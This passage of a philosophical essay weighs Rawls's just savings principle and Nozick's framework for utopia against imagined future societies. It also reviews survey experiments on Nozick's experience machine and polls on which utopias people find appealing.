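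Rawls thinks these people would refuse a perfectionist rule, under which the state would promote excellence in art and science. They know they may turn out to have religious or cultural commitments that they cannot put at risk, and a state that set out to maximise excellence might take a monk's chapel to make room for an opera house. Rawls thinks one person's work is often unquestionably better than another's, but he denies that this entitles anyone to more liberty or a larger share.

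So the third neighbour may not tax the others on the grounds that opera is intrinsically valuable, but he may persuade them to pay for it. Rawls describes a procedure in which citizens can vote to fund the arts for any reason they like, as long as no one is taxed without consent. He says a society could spend a sizable fraction of its resources this way.

Philosophers call this kind of view state neutrality about the good. A neutral state doesn't justify its laws by claiming that some ways of living are better than others. It doesn't have to make every way of living equally successful, so an opera house may still close for lack of an audience. Rawls wants the state to encourage a sense of justice in its citizens, so it isn't neutral about justice.

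He admits that moderate perfectionists, who treat excellence as one consideration among several, are "not easy to argue against". He replies that standards of excellence are vague, and that people tend to fall back on them when they want to ban something but can't show that it harms anyone. That is a good reason to distrust laws against "degrading" sexual relationships. It is a weaker reason to oppose a small tax for a concert hall, which hardly threatens anyone's conscience, and weaker still in a society so rich that nobody would notice the cost.

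### How much to leave to later generations

The difference principle cannot settle how much a generation should save. Later generations cannot help the worst-off of an earlier one, so those people would do best if nobody saved anything. Rawls therefore adds a "just savings principle". The people behind the veil of ignorance don't know which generation they belong to, and they agree on a schedule of saving for every stage of development. They find a fair rate by comparing what they would be willing to set aside for their children and grandchildren with what they would feel entitled to claim from their parents and grandparents.

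Poor societies have to save little and richer ones more, but only up to a point. Write *W* for a society's wealth, *J* for the wealth at which just institutions are secure and everyone can really exercise the basic liberties, and *s*(*W*) for the share of income that justice requires people to add to their capital. Then

*s*(*W*) > 0 if *W* < *J*, and *s*(*W*) = 0 if *W* ≥ *J*.

Capital here includes knowledge and culture as well as factories. Beyond *J*, people must still maintain what they inherited, but they don't have to add to it. Rawls thinks average income at that point may not be very high. He says people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that wealth beyond some level is "a meaningless distraction at best". People may save more for other reasons, but they do their descendants no injustice by leaving them a modest society instead of an abundant one.

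This limit protects earlier generations. A utilitarian calculation may require the poor of today to make enormous sacrifices for far richer people in the future, because those people may be so numerous and gain so much from invested capital. Giving wellbeing less weight the later it comes could avoid this result, but Rawls rejects that too, because people alive now would be using their position in time to favour themselves. He also discusses Keynes's remark that the great accumulation of capital before the First World War depended on very unequal wealth. In Rawls's view, that could excuse the inequality only if the workers of the time would have been even worse off without it, and benefits to their great-grandchildren would not be enough.

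Voters may still save too little. Rawls thinks a democratic government has no authority to overrule them. But he notes that voters can do irreversible damage to people who are not there to object, and that citizens may then have good reason for civil disobedience.

It is less clear that Rawls's argument protects people in the very distant future. Everyone behind the veil belongs to the same generation, and their agreement can't change whether earlier generations saved, so they might think they have nothing to gain by agreeing to save. Rawls dealt with this by supposing that they care about their descendants. *Justice and Future Generations* (Hubin, 1976) points out that such people could agree to save for only the next generation or two. That might be enough to build up capital, since each generation would pass some on, but people could use up natural resources as long as their grandchildren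 had enough. Tim Mulgan's lecture *Rawls and the future* (2011) discusses "time bombs", such as a cheap power plant that harms nobody for several centuries and then leaks radiation.

In the revised edition, Rawls also requires the parties to choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This seems to rule out time bombs, because anyone who might live near the leak would want her ancestors to have built a safer plant. Hubin had suggested a similar repair, letting the parties assume that their predecessors had also complied. In the master's thesis *Rawlsian Justice*, Forster (2019) argues for a simpler basis, which is that people have natural duties not to injure others and to help them, whether or not they get anything back. Hardly anyone thinks adults owe children nothing, even though children can't bargain with adults on equal terms either.

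### Rawls on chess and blades of grass

Rawls keeps the state out of such matters, but he does have views about what people enjoy. According to his Aristotelian Principle, people enjoy using abilities they have developed, and they enjoy it more when the ability is more developed or its use is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. He describes chains of activities in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some new ones, and he thinks people tend to move up the chains they have started on.

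They stop when further practice would cost more than it adds. If *E*(*k*) is the enjoyment of an activity at skill *k* and *C*(*k*) is the burden of reaching and keeping that skill, a person stops at about the point where

*E*′(*k*) = *C*′(*k*).

People have limited time, so they don't turn tying their shoelaces into an elaborate ritual, though Rawls suspects that a prisoner might do so with his daily routines. People also enjoy watching others do well what they never had time to learn, so nobody has to master every skill.

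Yudkowsky could agree with most of this. Rawls even explains the pleasure of complex activities partly by their novelty and the room they leave for invention. But Rawls assumes that natural talents have an upper limit, which Yudkowsky would raise. Yudkowsky also uses challenge and novelty to judge whether a future is good, while Rawls treats the enjoyment of skill as a fact of human psychology that helps explain what people value and that designers of institutions should take into account. If institutions leave no room for it, he warns, people will find their way of life dull and empty, as the residents of the seaside town did.

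Rawls imagines an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first wonder whether the man was neurotic. But if the man really enjoys nothing else and cannot change, Rawls accepts that a life built around counting grass is good for him. This man is not very different from Peer with his table legs, who horrified Yudkowsky. On Rawls's view, the state owes the grass counter the same liberty as the chess player, and a society in which everyone counted grass could be perfectly just.

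### Nozick on how people came by what they have

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to judging a society by who ends up with what. His entitlement theory has three parts. People may acquire things that nobody owns, as long as this doesn't leave others worse off. They may pass on what they own by gift or voluntary exchange. If someone got something by force, theft or fraud, the injustice needs to be put right. On this theory, any distribution that arises in these ways is just, however unequal it is. In the lively seaside town, the sale of the harbour involved a lie, so everything that followed from it is open to challenge.

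Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Nozick starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is ideal. A million fans then each happily pay 25 cents extra to see Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000 more than before. To keep the ideal distribution, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick concludes that a state may only protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts.

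Rawls's defenders can reply that he doesn't want anyone to supervise ticket sales. People would know the tax rates in advance and could spend the rest as they liked. The fans' consent also doesn't settle the matter for people who bought no tickets or for children not yet born, who have to live with whatever power Chamberlain's family gains from the money.

### A framework for many utopias

In the last part of his book, Nozick tries to show that a state that only protects people and their property is more inspiring than it sounds. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes his starting point, that the world you would most like to live in won't be exactly the one I would choose, so no single society could be best for everybody.

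He first describes a model in which you can create any world by imagining it, but the people in it can do the same and move out. If you imagine a world in which everyone serves you, they will leave for one in which they don't have to. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live.

In a stable world, nobody can exploit anybody else. Suppose the members of a choir get benefits worth 90 between them without Ana, and the choir would produce benefits worth 100 with her. They will want her as long as she takes no more than 10, and since rival choirs want her too, her share will rise towards 10. More generally, if *V*(*S*) is what a group *S* can produce for its members, a newcomer *i* can expect about

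*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*).

People can't create real worlds this way, so Nozick looks for the nearest practical equivalent, which he thinks is the minimal state. Under it, anyone may found a monastery, a communist commune or a city of opera lovers, as long as nobody is forced to join or stay. A community may have strict internal rules that the state could never impose on everyone. Nozick also thinks nobody knows enough to design the best society in advance, so it is better to let people try many kinds and abandon the ones that fail. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, calls the result an "inspiring meta-utopia". In a later book, Nozick kept this division between what the state enforces and what people choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he distinguished several layers of ethics there and held that a society may enforce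 only respect for people's negative rights, or rights against interference, with the higher layers left voluntary.

### Who can leave?

The argument depends on people leaving communities that are bad for them. If a person's life is worth *u* where she lives and *u*′ elsewhere, and leaving costs her *c*, she stays whenever

*u* ≥ *u*′ − *c*.

Someone whose life is worth 40 at home and would be worth 70 elsewhere will stay if she would lose 35 by leaving. Those losses include her fare, and probably also her friends, her language and her standing in her faith. Communities can therefore last a long time without being good for their members, and some will last because they have made leaving hard. Wealth would reduce some of these losses, but it wouldn't replace a family that stopped speaking to her.

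Children are a harder problem, as Nozick admits. They didn't choose their community, and they can't choose another unless they know about it. Some parents care a great deal about keeping them from finding out. If the state makes those parents send their children to a school where they will learn about other communities, it is arguably doing more than preventing force and fraud. In a future where people can design minds, a community could go further and raise children who were incapable of wanting to leave. Nobody would leave, so we couldn't use departures to judge whether the community was good.

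People also start with very different things to offer. In the choir example, a person whose presence adds nothing for the others would get nothing. In the real world, earlier arrivals may also own all the land, and someone with no property can only choose among the terms that owners offer. Nozick would leave such a person to charity, unless her poverty came from a past injustice that still needs correcting.

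A somewhat larger state could better achieve what Nozick wants. It could pay the fare of anyone who wanted to leave, make sure every child learned what other communities existed, and give everyone enough to help found a new one. People's differences are a good argument for letting them form many kinds of community, but they don't show that the state must be minimal. Nozick has to rely on his theory of property for that. Rawls also expects people to pursue their ideals in voluntary associations, and he and Nozick disagree mainly about what each person should have before joining one.

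### Having the same, and having enough

Egalitarians generally want more equality than Nozick's theory guarantees, and some think Rawls also allows too much inequality. Some object whenever one person is worse off than another through no choice of her own. Others, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care mostly about how people treat each other, and want a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. If later generations are going to be richer than we are, the simplest form of equality oddly gives us a reason to leave them less. Egalitarians can ask instead that each generation leave the next at least as well placed as it was. People who never meet can't look down on each other, but an earlier generation can still dominate a later one, for example by giving it a constitution that nobody can change.

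Sufficiency theorists think what matters is that people have enough. Harry Frankfurt, who made the view well known in the 1980s, saw nothing troubling in a gap between two people who both have plenty. On this view, we owe later generations the means to live decent lives, and Rawls's requirement to save is similar because it stops at *J*. It is hard to decide where to draw the line, since someone just below it has a strong claim while someone just above it may have none. In a very rich society, everyone would also be above a line drawn at a decent human life as we know it, so the theory couldn't help people choose between a comfortable future and a vastly better one.

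### Would abundance make justice pointless?

Hume thought that justice is useful only under certain conditions, which Rawls adopts as "the circumstances of justice". Resources must be moderately scarce, with enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough for everyone to have all they want. Nobody needs rules about who owns the air, for example, because there is plenty for everyone. People must also have separate aims and only limited concern for each other. Close friends don't usually keep track of what they owe each other.

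Abundance would change these conditions less than one might expect, because scarcity depends on what people want as well as on how much there is. A hundred billion people who each want a garden may have all the land they can use. But if a follower of Sidgwick wants to turn every reachable star into hedonium and a neighbour wants the same stars left alone, no number of stars would satisfy both, even if both are entirely unselfish. Rawls remarks that the ideals of saints and heroes can conflict as irreconcilably as any other interests, and that only saints who agreed on a single ideal could do without justice.

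Some things would stay scarce even if people's demands were modest. Only one yacht can be the longest, and only one person can own the bay where his grandparents met. Nozick suggested that people would suffer less from comparing themselves with others if they had many things to be good at, and abundance should help provide them. But abundance can't give every voter a larger say, since each of *N* equal voters has 1/*N* of it.

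Power may be the most important thing left to share. Rawls distinguishes a welfare state, which helps people who have fallen behind, from a property-owning democracy, which spreads the ownership of capital widely from the start. He prefers the second because in a welfare state a few owners could control the economy and, indirectly, politics. If machines did all the work, a welfare state could give everyone a high income while a few families owned the machines, and those families might control the government. Barrett and Schmidt mention a worse possibility, that a dictator with AI-driven surveillance and a greatly extended life might hold power for a very long time.

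The first rules for dividing up space would matter a great deal too. On Nozick's view, whoever first reached and used an empty star system could own it, provided this left nobody worse off. If others could never have reached it, that condition would be easy to meet, and a few early expeditions might own a galaxy. People born later would find everything already taken and might consider the first-come rule unfair. Rawls would allow the early expeditions a larger share only if this made the worst-off group as well off as possible, while a strict egalitarian would divide the resources equally.

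Hume also assumed that people are roughly equal in strength. He imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment, and thought we should treat them gently but would not owe them justice. People in the distant future are in that position towards us, since they can't resist anything we do. In a world of very powerful machines, most people might be in the same position towards whoever controlled the machines. Hubin noticed that if justice applied only where Hume's conditions held, people could avoid duties of justice towards their descendants by leaving them destitute, because whether a later generation lives in moderate scarcity depends partly on how much earlier ones save. Hume's conditions may explain how people came to have rules of justice, but they are a poor guide to who is entitled to justice.

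### The three futures and what people are due

Rawls would approve of the modest just society. It has honest courts and rules that everyone can accept, and justice doesn't require its people to become richer or more numerous or to settle the stars. The tedious jobs might bother him, since he thinks people want meaningful work, but he doesn't regard defining such work as a problem of justice. A sufficiency theorist would also approve if everybody had enough. Nozick would want to know how people acquired their property, and whether anyone paid taxes for more than protection. He might still find some of the rules unjust, because people may not have consented to rules they can accept.

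MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say who owns what or who governs in their free and abundant society, so none of these theories can settle whether it is just. The society might closely resemble Nozick's framework, with thousands of communities and free movement between them, or a few kind families might own all of it. Nozick could accept ownership by a few families if they had acquired everything fairly, but Rawls and the egalitarians would not, even if everyone were equally happy in both versions.

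The bliss future raises almost no questions of justice once it exists, because its minds have no plans and make no claims on each other. Rawls thinks beings are owed equal justice if they can have a sense of justice and a conception of their own good, and minds that never learn or become anything appear to have neither. The people who built this future may have acted unjustly, for instance by using resources that belonged to others, even if nobody suffered. If they acted justly, these theories give no grounds for objecting to the bliss future or for judging the modest just society better. Rawls does argue that people in a just society are better off for having a sense of justice, but that is a claim about what makes a life good, not about what anyone is due.

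## Whether only experience matters

If the people who built the bliss future wronged nobody, anyone who still objects to it has to say what its minds are missing. Sidgwick would say they miss nothing, since they feel wonderful. Yudkowsky, Hurka and other defenders of objective goods think these minds lack a great deal, even though they will never notice. Defenders of the experiential view and their opponents disagree about whether anything outside a person's experience can make her life better or worse. Philosophers have argued about this for fifty years, mostly by discussing Nozick's experience machine.

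### The machine

*The Experience Machine*, a short passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes neuropsychologists who can make you feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. In the tank, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them.

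Nozick expected readers to refuse, for three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine limits people to a world that other people made, without contact with any deeper reality. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach something deeper.

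Nozick considered whether better machines could answer these complaints. A transformation machine could first make you as brave as you liked, and a result machine could produce whatever effects you would have had on the world. He found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us, and suggested that we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Robert Nozick made the stay in the experience machine permanent and added a case that involves no technology. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but he never finds out that critics snicker at his work behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however happy it felt. The man is happy because he thinks he is loved, and he wants that to be true.

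### From what people want to what is good for them

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in slides for a talk, set out what may be the best version of Nozick's argument. Shortened a little, it has five premises:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even if they ignore their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
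4. The best explanation of why it matters to them is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good for people in itself.

So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

People often confuse two conclusions here. One is that pleasure is not all we want. This requires only the first three premises, and a hedonist can accept it, as Sidgwick did. The other is that pleasure is not all that is good for us, which also requires the fourth premise. A woman may want there to be whales in the Pacific ten thousand years from now, for the whales' sake. If there are, she gets what she wanted, but few people would say her own life went better because of it. People might likewise refuse the machine because of something they value other than their own good.

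Nozick thought that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He denied that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give people what they desire, since that explanation would turn his argument into a defence of the preference view. The preference view also has difficulty with the machine, because a minority of people want to plug in, and on that view they would apparently be better off inside. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also doubts that desire-based theories escape the problem.

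The argument counts as much against the richer experiential view as against hedonism. Someone who values the feeling of understanding something deeply, and not only the pleasure of it, can have that feeling in the tank too.

### Are people just attached to the life they have?

The second premise is about what people choose and the third is about why, so philosophers have tested both with surveys. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine seemed not to accept the terms of the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. For example, some worried that the machine would malfunction, though Nozick's machine works perfectly.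 Another 9 per cent said roughly that coming out every two years would be depressing.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes his wording, in which an official apologises because "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The students could go back to their real life, or stay connected and have the memory of the conversation removed. About 24 students read each version of the story. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only three chose to leave the machine. When told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to leave. When told only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, 59 per cent stayed.

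De Brigard concluded that people's refusals to enter the machine are due in large part to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality when he reversed the story, but that figure comes from the version in which reality meant prison, which students had an obvious reason to avoid. In the Monaco version, which is a better test, half the students chose to stay in the machine, far more than the 16 per cent of Weijers's students who were willing to enter one. But the sample was so small that the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

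Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the story also doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable. Leaving the machine means losing everyone you have ever known, and Basil Smith, another critic, argued that people who chose to stay were rationally holding on to people and places they valued. In his own test, on a more varied group from two countries, he stressed that participants would have to start a new life outside, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

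Weijers tried to remove these influences one at a time. In his final version, a stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 per cent of some eighty students chose the machine.

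In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks down the rise from 16 per cent. Rewriting the story to reduce distractions, such as distrust of the machine, accounted for about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added another 12, as did saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in each place. Only the last change comes close to isolating status quo bias. People may choose differently for a stranger because they are less biased, but perhaps also because they care more about his comfort than about whether he achieves anything real.

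### People, pills and philosophers

Survey stories usually tell people to ignore their duties to others, but many can't. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Löhr, tested whether professional philosophers are better at this. One philosopher who refused the machine explained, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Among those who chose reality, Löhr found signs that 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people had misread or resisted the story. Philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than other people's. These results make it hard to dismiss the student surveys on the grounds that experts know better. They don't show how philosophical training affects judgment because, as Mackiewicz (2023) notes, earlier tests of this kind compared separate groups at one time instead of following the same people through training.

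Even a strict hedonist might have a moral reason to refuse to plug into the experience machine. If she wants the most happiness for everyone, she should stay outside and persuade two other people to plug in.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 American adults online whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that held only one person and simulated better versions of their friends. This time 42 per cent said yes. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, and 68 per cent of them said yes. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) infers that people matter more to us than reality does.

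That seems right if "reality" means the physical world, but it weakens Nozick's argument less than it seems to. Staying out let people keep their real friends in the first survey but not in the second. The rise of 26 points suggests many people value real friends over perfect imitations, and being connected with a real person is one kind of contact with reality. However, some may have been unable to put their duties aside, and these surveys can't show which motive people had.

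Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that would make people feel much better without changing how they perceived the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people in their study accepted a machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. A pill is more familiar than a machine and doesn't cut people off from their friends. The encyclopedia includes the objection that the pill raises a different question, whether our feelings should suit our circumstances, because someone who has taken it might feel delighted at a funeral. The objection is fair, but it also means that people who refuse the pill may do so because they value feelings that suit their circumstances, a value that hedonists deny.

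In Weijers's tests, life in the machine was much more pleasant than real life. Rowland instead made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online which one a character named Boris should choose. Of these, 73 (more than 90 per cent) chose reality. According to the encyclopedia, offering only two answers was a serious flaw because a hedonist would want to answer that it makes no difference. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most respondents said something about reality mattering in itself.

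### How much of the argument survives

These results are easier to compare if contact with reality is allowed to have some value of its own. Let *d* be the extra pleasure the machine offers and *r* the value of the contact with reality that a person would lose by entering. If nothing else matters, the machine life is better for her when

*d* > *r*.

For a hedonist *r* is zero, so any extra pleasure should decide the choice. If *r* is positive but moderate, people should choose reality when the pleasure is equal, be divided when the machine is much more pleasant, and choose the machine when the alternative is prison. People's actual choices roughly fit this pattern. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism", meaning that other things are good for us too but that pleasure counts for more than any of them.

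So the surveys have weakened the second premise without showing that hedonism is true. The vast majority Nozick expected appears only in some versions of the story. But even in the version Weijers designed to be fair, about 45 per cent thought Boris should choose the life that would feel far worse. Weijers concludes that the results give no strong evidence for or against views on which only experience matters. In later slides, Weijers and Nicholls propose a new test, in which people rate two whole lives from 1 to 10, a very happy one in the machine and a slightly happy real one. They also propose a stricter standard, that it is reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favour the life in the machine. Hedonism would fail this test if the answers were as divided as those about Boris.

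Nearly all this evidence comes from students and online workers in English-speaking countries. In an exploratory analysis, Weijers found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept the machine. These findings make sense, but they may be due to chance because he didn't correct for the many traits he tested. Attitudes may also change as virtual worlds become familiar. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions people who find meaning in Second Life, a virtual world, though their companions there are usually real people.

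Research on wellbeing in general also fits the mixed view. *Evaluating others' well-being*, a survey experiment about fictional Japanese celebrities, cites earlier findings that ordinary people's idea of wellbeing combines happiness, satisfied desires and good objective conditions. This helps explain why people's answers are divided when these conflict in a story.

### Two replies from the hedonist

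Hedonists can explain why people care about reality without supposing that it has value of its own. False beliefs, whether about a spouse's loyalty or the strength of ice, usually lead to trouble, so people learn to care about truth. They go on caring even when a thought experiment stipulates that ignorance will do no harm. Matthew Silverstein (2000) defended a strong version of this reply, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine.

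People who refuse the machine seem to be turning down pleasure, so Silverstein has to say that they refuse because of a desire for pleasure they aren't aware of, which is hard to test. The milder claim, that we learned to value truth because it usually benefits us, is much more plausible. But explaining how people came to care about something doesn't show that they are wrong to care. People who collect banknotes for what the notes can buy usually lose interest when the notes become worthless. If we cared about truth only because it benefits us, we should lose interest in it just as easily when it stops benefiting us. Yet many people who understand that the deceived father will never suffer for his mistake still think his life is worse for it.

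The other reply is that choices are poor evidence of value. People often choose things that are bad for them, and they may refuse the machine out of fear, habit or duty. Eden Lin (2016) therefore compares two people without asking anyone to choose. Their lives feel exactly the same throughout, but A lives in reality and B lives in a machine, and nobody depends on B or cares about him. Lin argues that A's life is better for A than B's is for B. Hedonism implies that it can't be, so he concludes that hedonism is false. Because nobody has to enter or leave the machine, distrust of it and attachment to the status quo should not affect the comparison.

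Weijers and Nicholls call the difficulty with this version the "freebie problem". A's life has everything that B's has, with contact with reality thrown in for nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *c* that such contact improves a life, and that it would do so by an amount *r*. The expected advantage of A's life is then

*c* × *r*,

which is positive even if *c* is only 0.01. A person who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should still pick A's life, to be on the safe side.

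This is a good objection to Rowland's survey but a weaker one to Lin, who asks whether A's life is better, not which life to pick. The near-hedonist should pick A's life in case hedonism is false, since he loses nothing if it is true, but he can still believe that the two lives are probably equally good. Someone who finds it plain, on reflection, that A's life is better isn't merely being cautious. The hedonist can reject her judgment, and Lin has no further argument to persuade him.

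Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that morality influences the judgment that A is better off. They point out that A does some good in the world while B does none, so we may be admiring A instead of assessing his well-being. We can remove this influence by comparing two women who each spend fifty years alone watching comets, never tell anyone what they see, and do no one else any good. One has a telescope, and the other has a machine that gives her identical experiences. The first woman still seems to have had something the second only thought she had, though the difference feels smaller than the one between the loved father and the deceived one. This suggests that de Lazari-Radek and Singer are partly right, and that other people's love accounts for much of what we value in contact with reality.

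### A machine for everyone

Nozick's machine isolates its user, but a rich civilisation could put everybody into the same simulated world. He considered this in 1989 and thought such a machine might be less objectionable but would still be objectionable. He said that people want to share a world and also want that world to be actual.

Suppose Ama and her neighbours move into a simulated valley. The river and their stone bridge are simulated, but the neighbours are real, and what each person does affects what the others experience. If Ama comforts a friend, the friend really is comforted. If she finds the fault in the wooden frame for the bridge, she has really solved a problem, even though the wood is simulated. Nozick's first reason for not plugging into the experience machine, that people want to do things, is much weaker here. So is his second, that people want to be a certain kind of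 person, because how Ama treats her neighbours shows whether she is patient or cruel.

Both reasons apply again if the machine decides in advance what happens. In Nozick's original story, people choose their experiences beforehand, and he doubted that anyone on the machine would make real choices. If a program had already settled that Ama would find the fault and her neighbour would forgive her, they would share the experience, but neither of them would have done anything. So the shared valley is much better if its people decide what happens next.

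The third reason still applies, because people made the valley and its laws of nature. An astronomer living there would only be studying a programmer's decisions, unless she could also use instruments outside the simulation. But she could study mathematics and other people as well as anyone, since the programmer invented neither. Nozick has people forget that they plugged in, but a civilisation could tell the residents where they were, and they would then be no more deceived than people who have moved to an artificial island. They would still lose contact with wild nature and with whatever in the universe nobody designed. Some people would find that a terrible loss, though others already spend nearly all their time in cities and wouldn't miss it much.

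The free and abundant society could therefore exist partly in shared simulations and keep most of its value, even for people who reject the experiential view.

The story of the deceived father doesn't count against the bliss future, because its minds have no beliefs about friends or achievements and so can't be deceived about them. But Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine apply even more strongly to this future, since its minds do nothing, have little or no character, and have no contact with each other or with anything else.

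Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a similar future, in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high without any simulated world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 5.3 per cent said this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve". The encyclopedia warns that people may have imagined the high as boring or disgusting, although it is assumed to be neither for those who feel it. They may also have pictured themselves and their families giving up their present lives, whereas the minds in the bliss future never had other lives to give up.

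Someone who trusts these reactions still has to decide how much to value contact with reality. Each mind in the bliss future feels better than a person in the free and abundant society, but people in that society are already wonderfully happy, so even a moderate value for contact could put their society first. The gap in pleasure is much larger between the bliss future and the modest just society, where people have tedious jobs and some are unhappily married. Someone who values both pleasure and contact with reality could consistently rank the free and abundant society first, the bliss future second, and the modest just society third.

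## Whether people would want such a future and go on enjoying it

Most people who read a description of a utopia don't want to move there, and psychologists have long suspected that people who get what they wanted soon return to their usual mood. If both are right, few people would choose to live in the free and abundant society, and those who did would be disappointed. Yet philosophers who rank futures tend to assume that people would like living in the best ones.

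### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that utopias sound unappealing more because of how they are described than because of what they would be like. His main example is the novel *Walden Two*, whose characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and whatever else they like. He admits that each sentence of a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement on life today. But he pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it's all for. When he learns that the community raises children communally and has a taboo on personal thanks, it starts to remind him of *Brave New World*.

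He thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict. People bond by getting through difficulties together, and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. Utopias also sound homogeneous, because a writer has to describe a particular way of life, and any one way of life appeals to only a few readers. When readers imagine everyone living that way, they suspect that people are being forced to. And utopias sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and a short description leaves out most of these.

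The last two faults may come more from how the world is described than from the world itself. A guidebook that covered France by following one family through one day would make the whole country seem uniform and regimented.

But this explanation could excuse almost any bad idea. Someone who wants to ban personal thanks can always say that critics object because the proposal is strange. Dullness is a different objection, because a world without conflict might really be dull to live in, as Orwell and Yudkowsky both feared. So readers who dislike a utopia may be missing something the writer had no room to mention, or something the world itself would lack.

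### What people say when asked

To find out which utopias appeal to people, Karnofsky collected descriptions from existing books, wrote some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them through Positly, an online survey service. On a five-point scale, no utopia averaged as high as 4. The best-scoring one resembled Nozick's framework. In it, people may do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Its high rating surprised him because his respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. A utopia he had written that centered on government scored very poorly.

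Single features were far more popular. In a follow-up essay, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher. Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. If a description has ten features and each independently puts off a random tenth of readers, only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) will like all ten. A society made up entirely of popular features could therefore still have few wholehearted supporters.

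The EA Forum essay *What if AI development goes well* reasonably takes the poll as evidence that people dislike utopias with no room for different ways of life. A version of the freedom-based utopia that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment still came third, so the freedom-based utopia's success wasn't due only to those benefits. But a description with little detail about daily life also lets readers imagine a life they would enjoy, and the poll can't distinguish a love of freedom from the appeal of a vague description. It also can't explain why someone would give a low score to a world in which, by stipulation, everyone is happy. They may not believe that everyone would be happy, or they may want something besides happiness.

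Other surveys give a similarly mixed picture. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) studied ordinary people's utopias in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most respondents converged on one of four visions, called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. All four appeared across the countries, though in different proportions. People agree across borders more than one might expect, but the Primitivist and Futurist visions would be hard to combine in one place.

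A more recent LessWrong post, *My hobby running deranged surveys*, describes polls of 200 to 500 Americans on questions that pollsters rarely ask. Only 51 per cent were in favour of literal post-scarcity. With samples that small, the true figure could easily be four to seven points higher or lower, but even the higher figure would be surprisingly low for an offer of plenty for all. One reader suggested that people distrust anything that sounds too good to be true, and would also refuse if a stranger phoned and offered to halve their car insurance. He proposed testing this by adding the insurance offer to a poll. Another reader thought that many people find meaning in work and fear it would lose that meaning if it became optional.

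Living forever in good health was popular compared with the other proposals in these polls. A reader pointed out that respondents were asked whether they would like this for themselves, and wondered whether people would also say the world would be better if everyone could live this way. The distinction matters for Karnofsky's poll as well, since someone might happily move to a society she thought was bad for most people, or admire one she would hate to live in.

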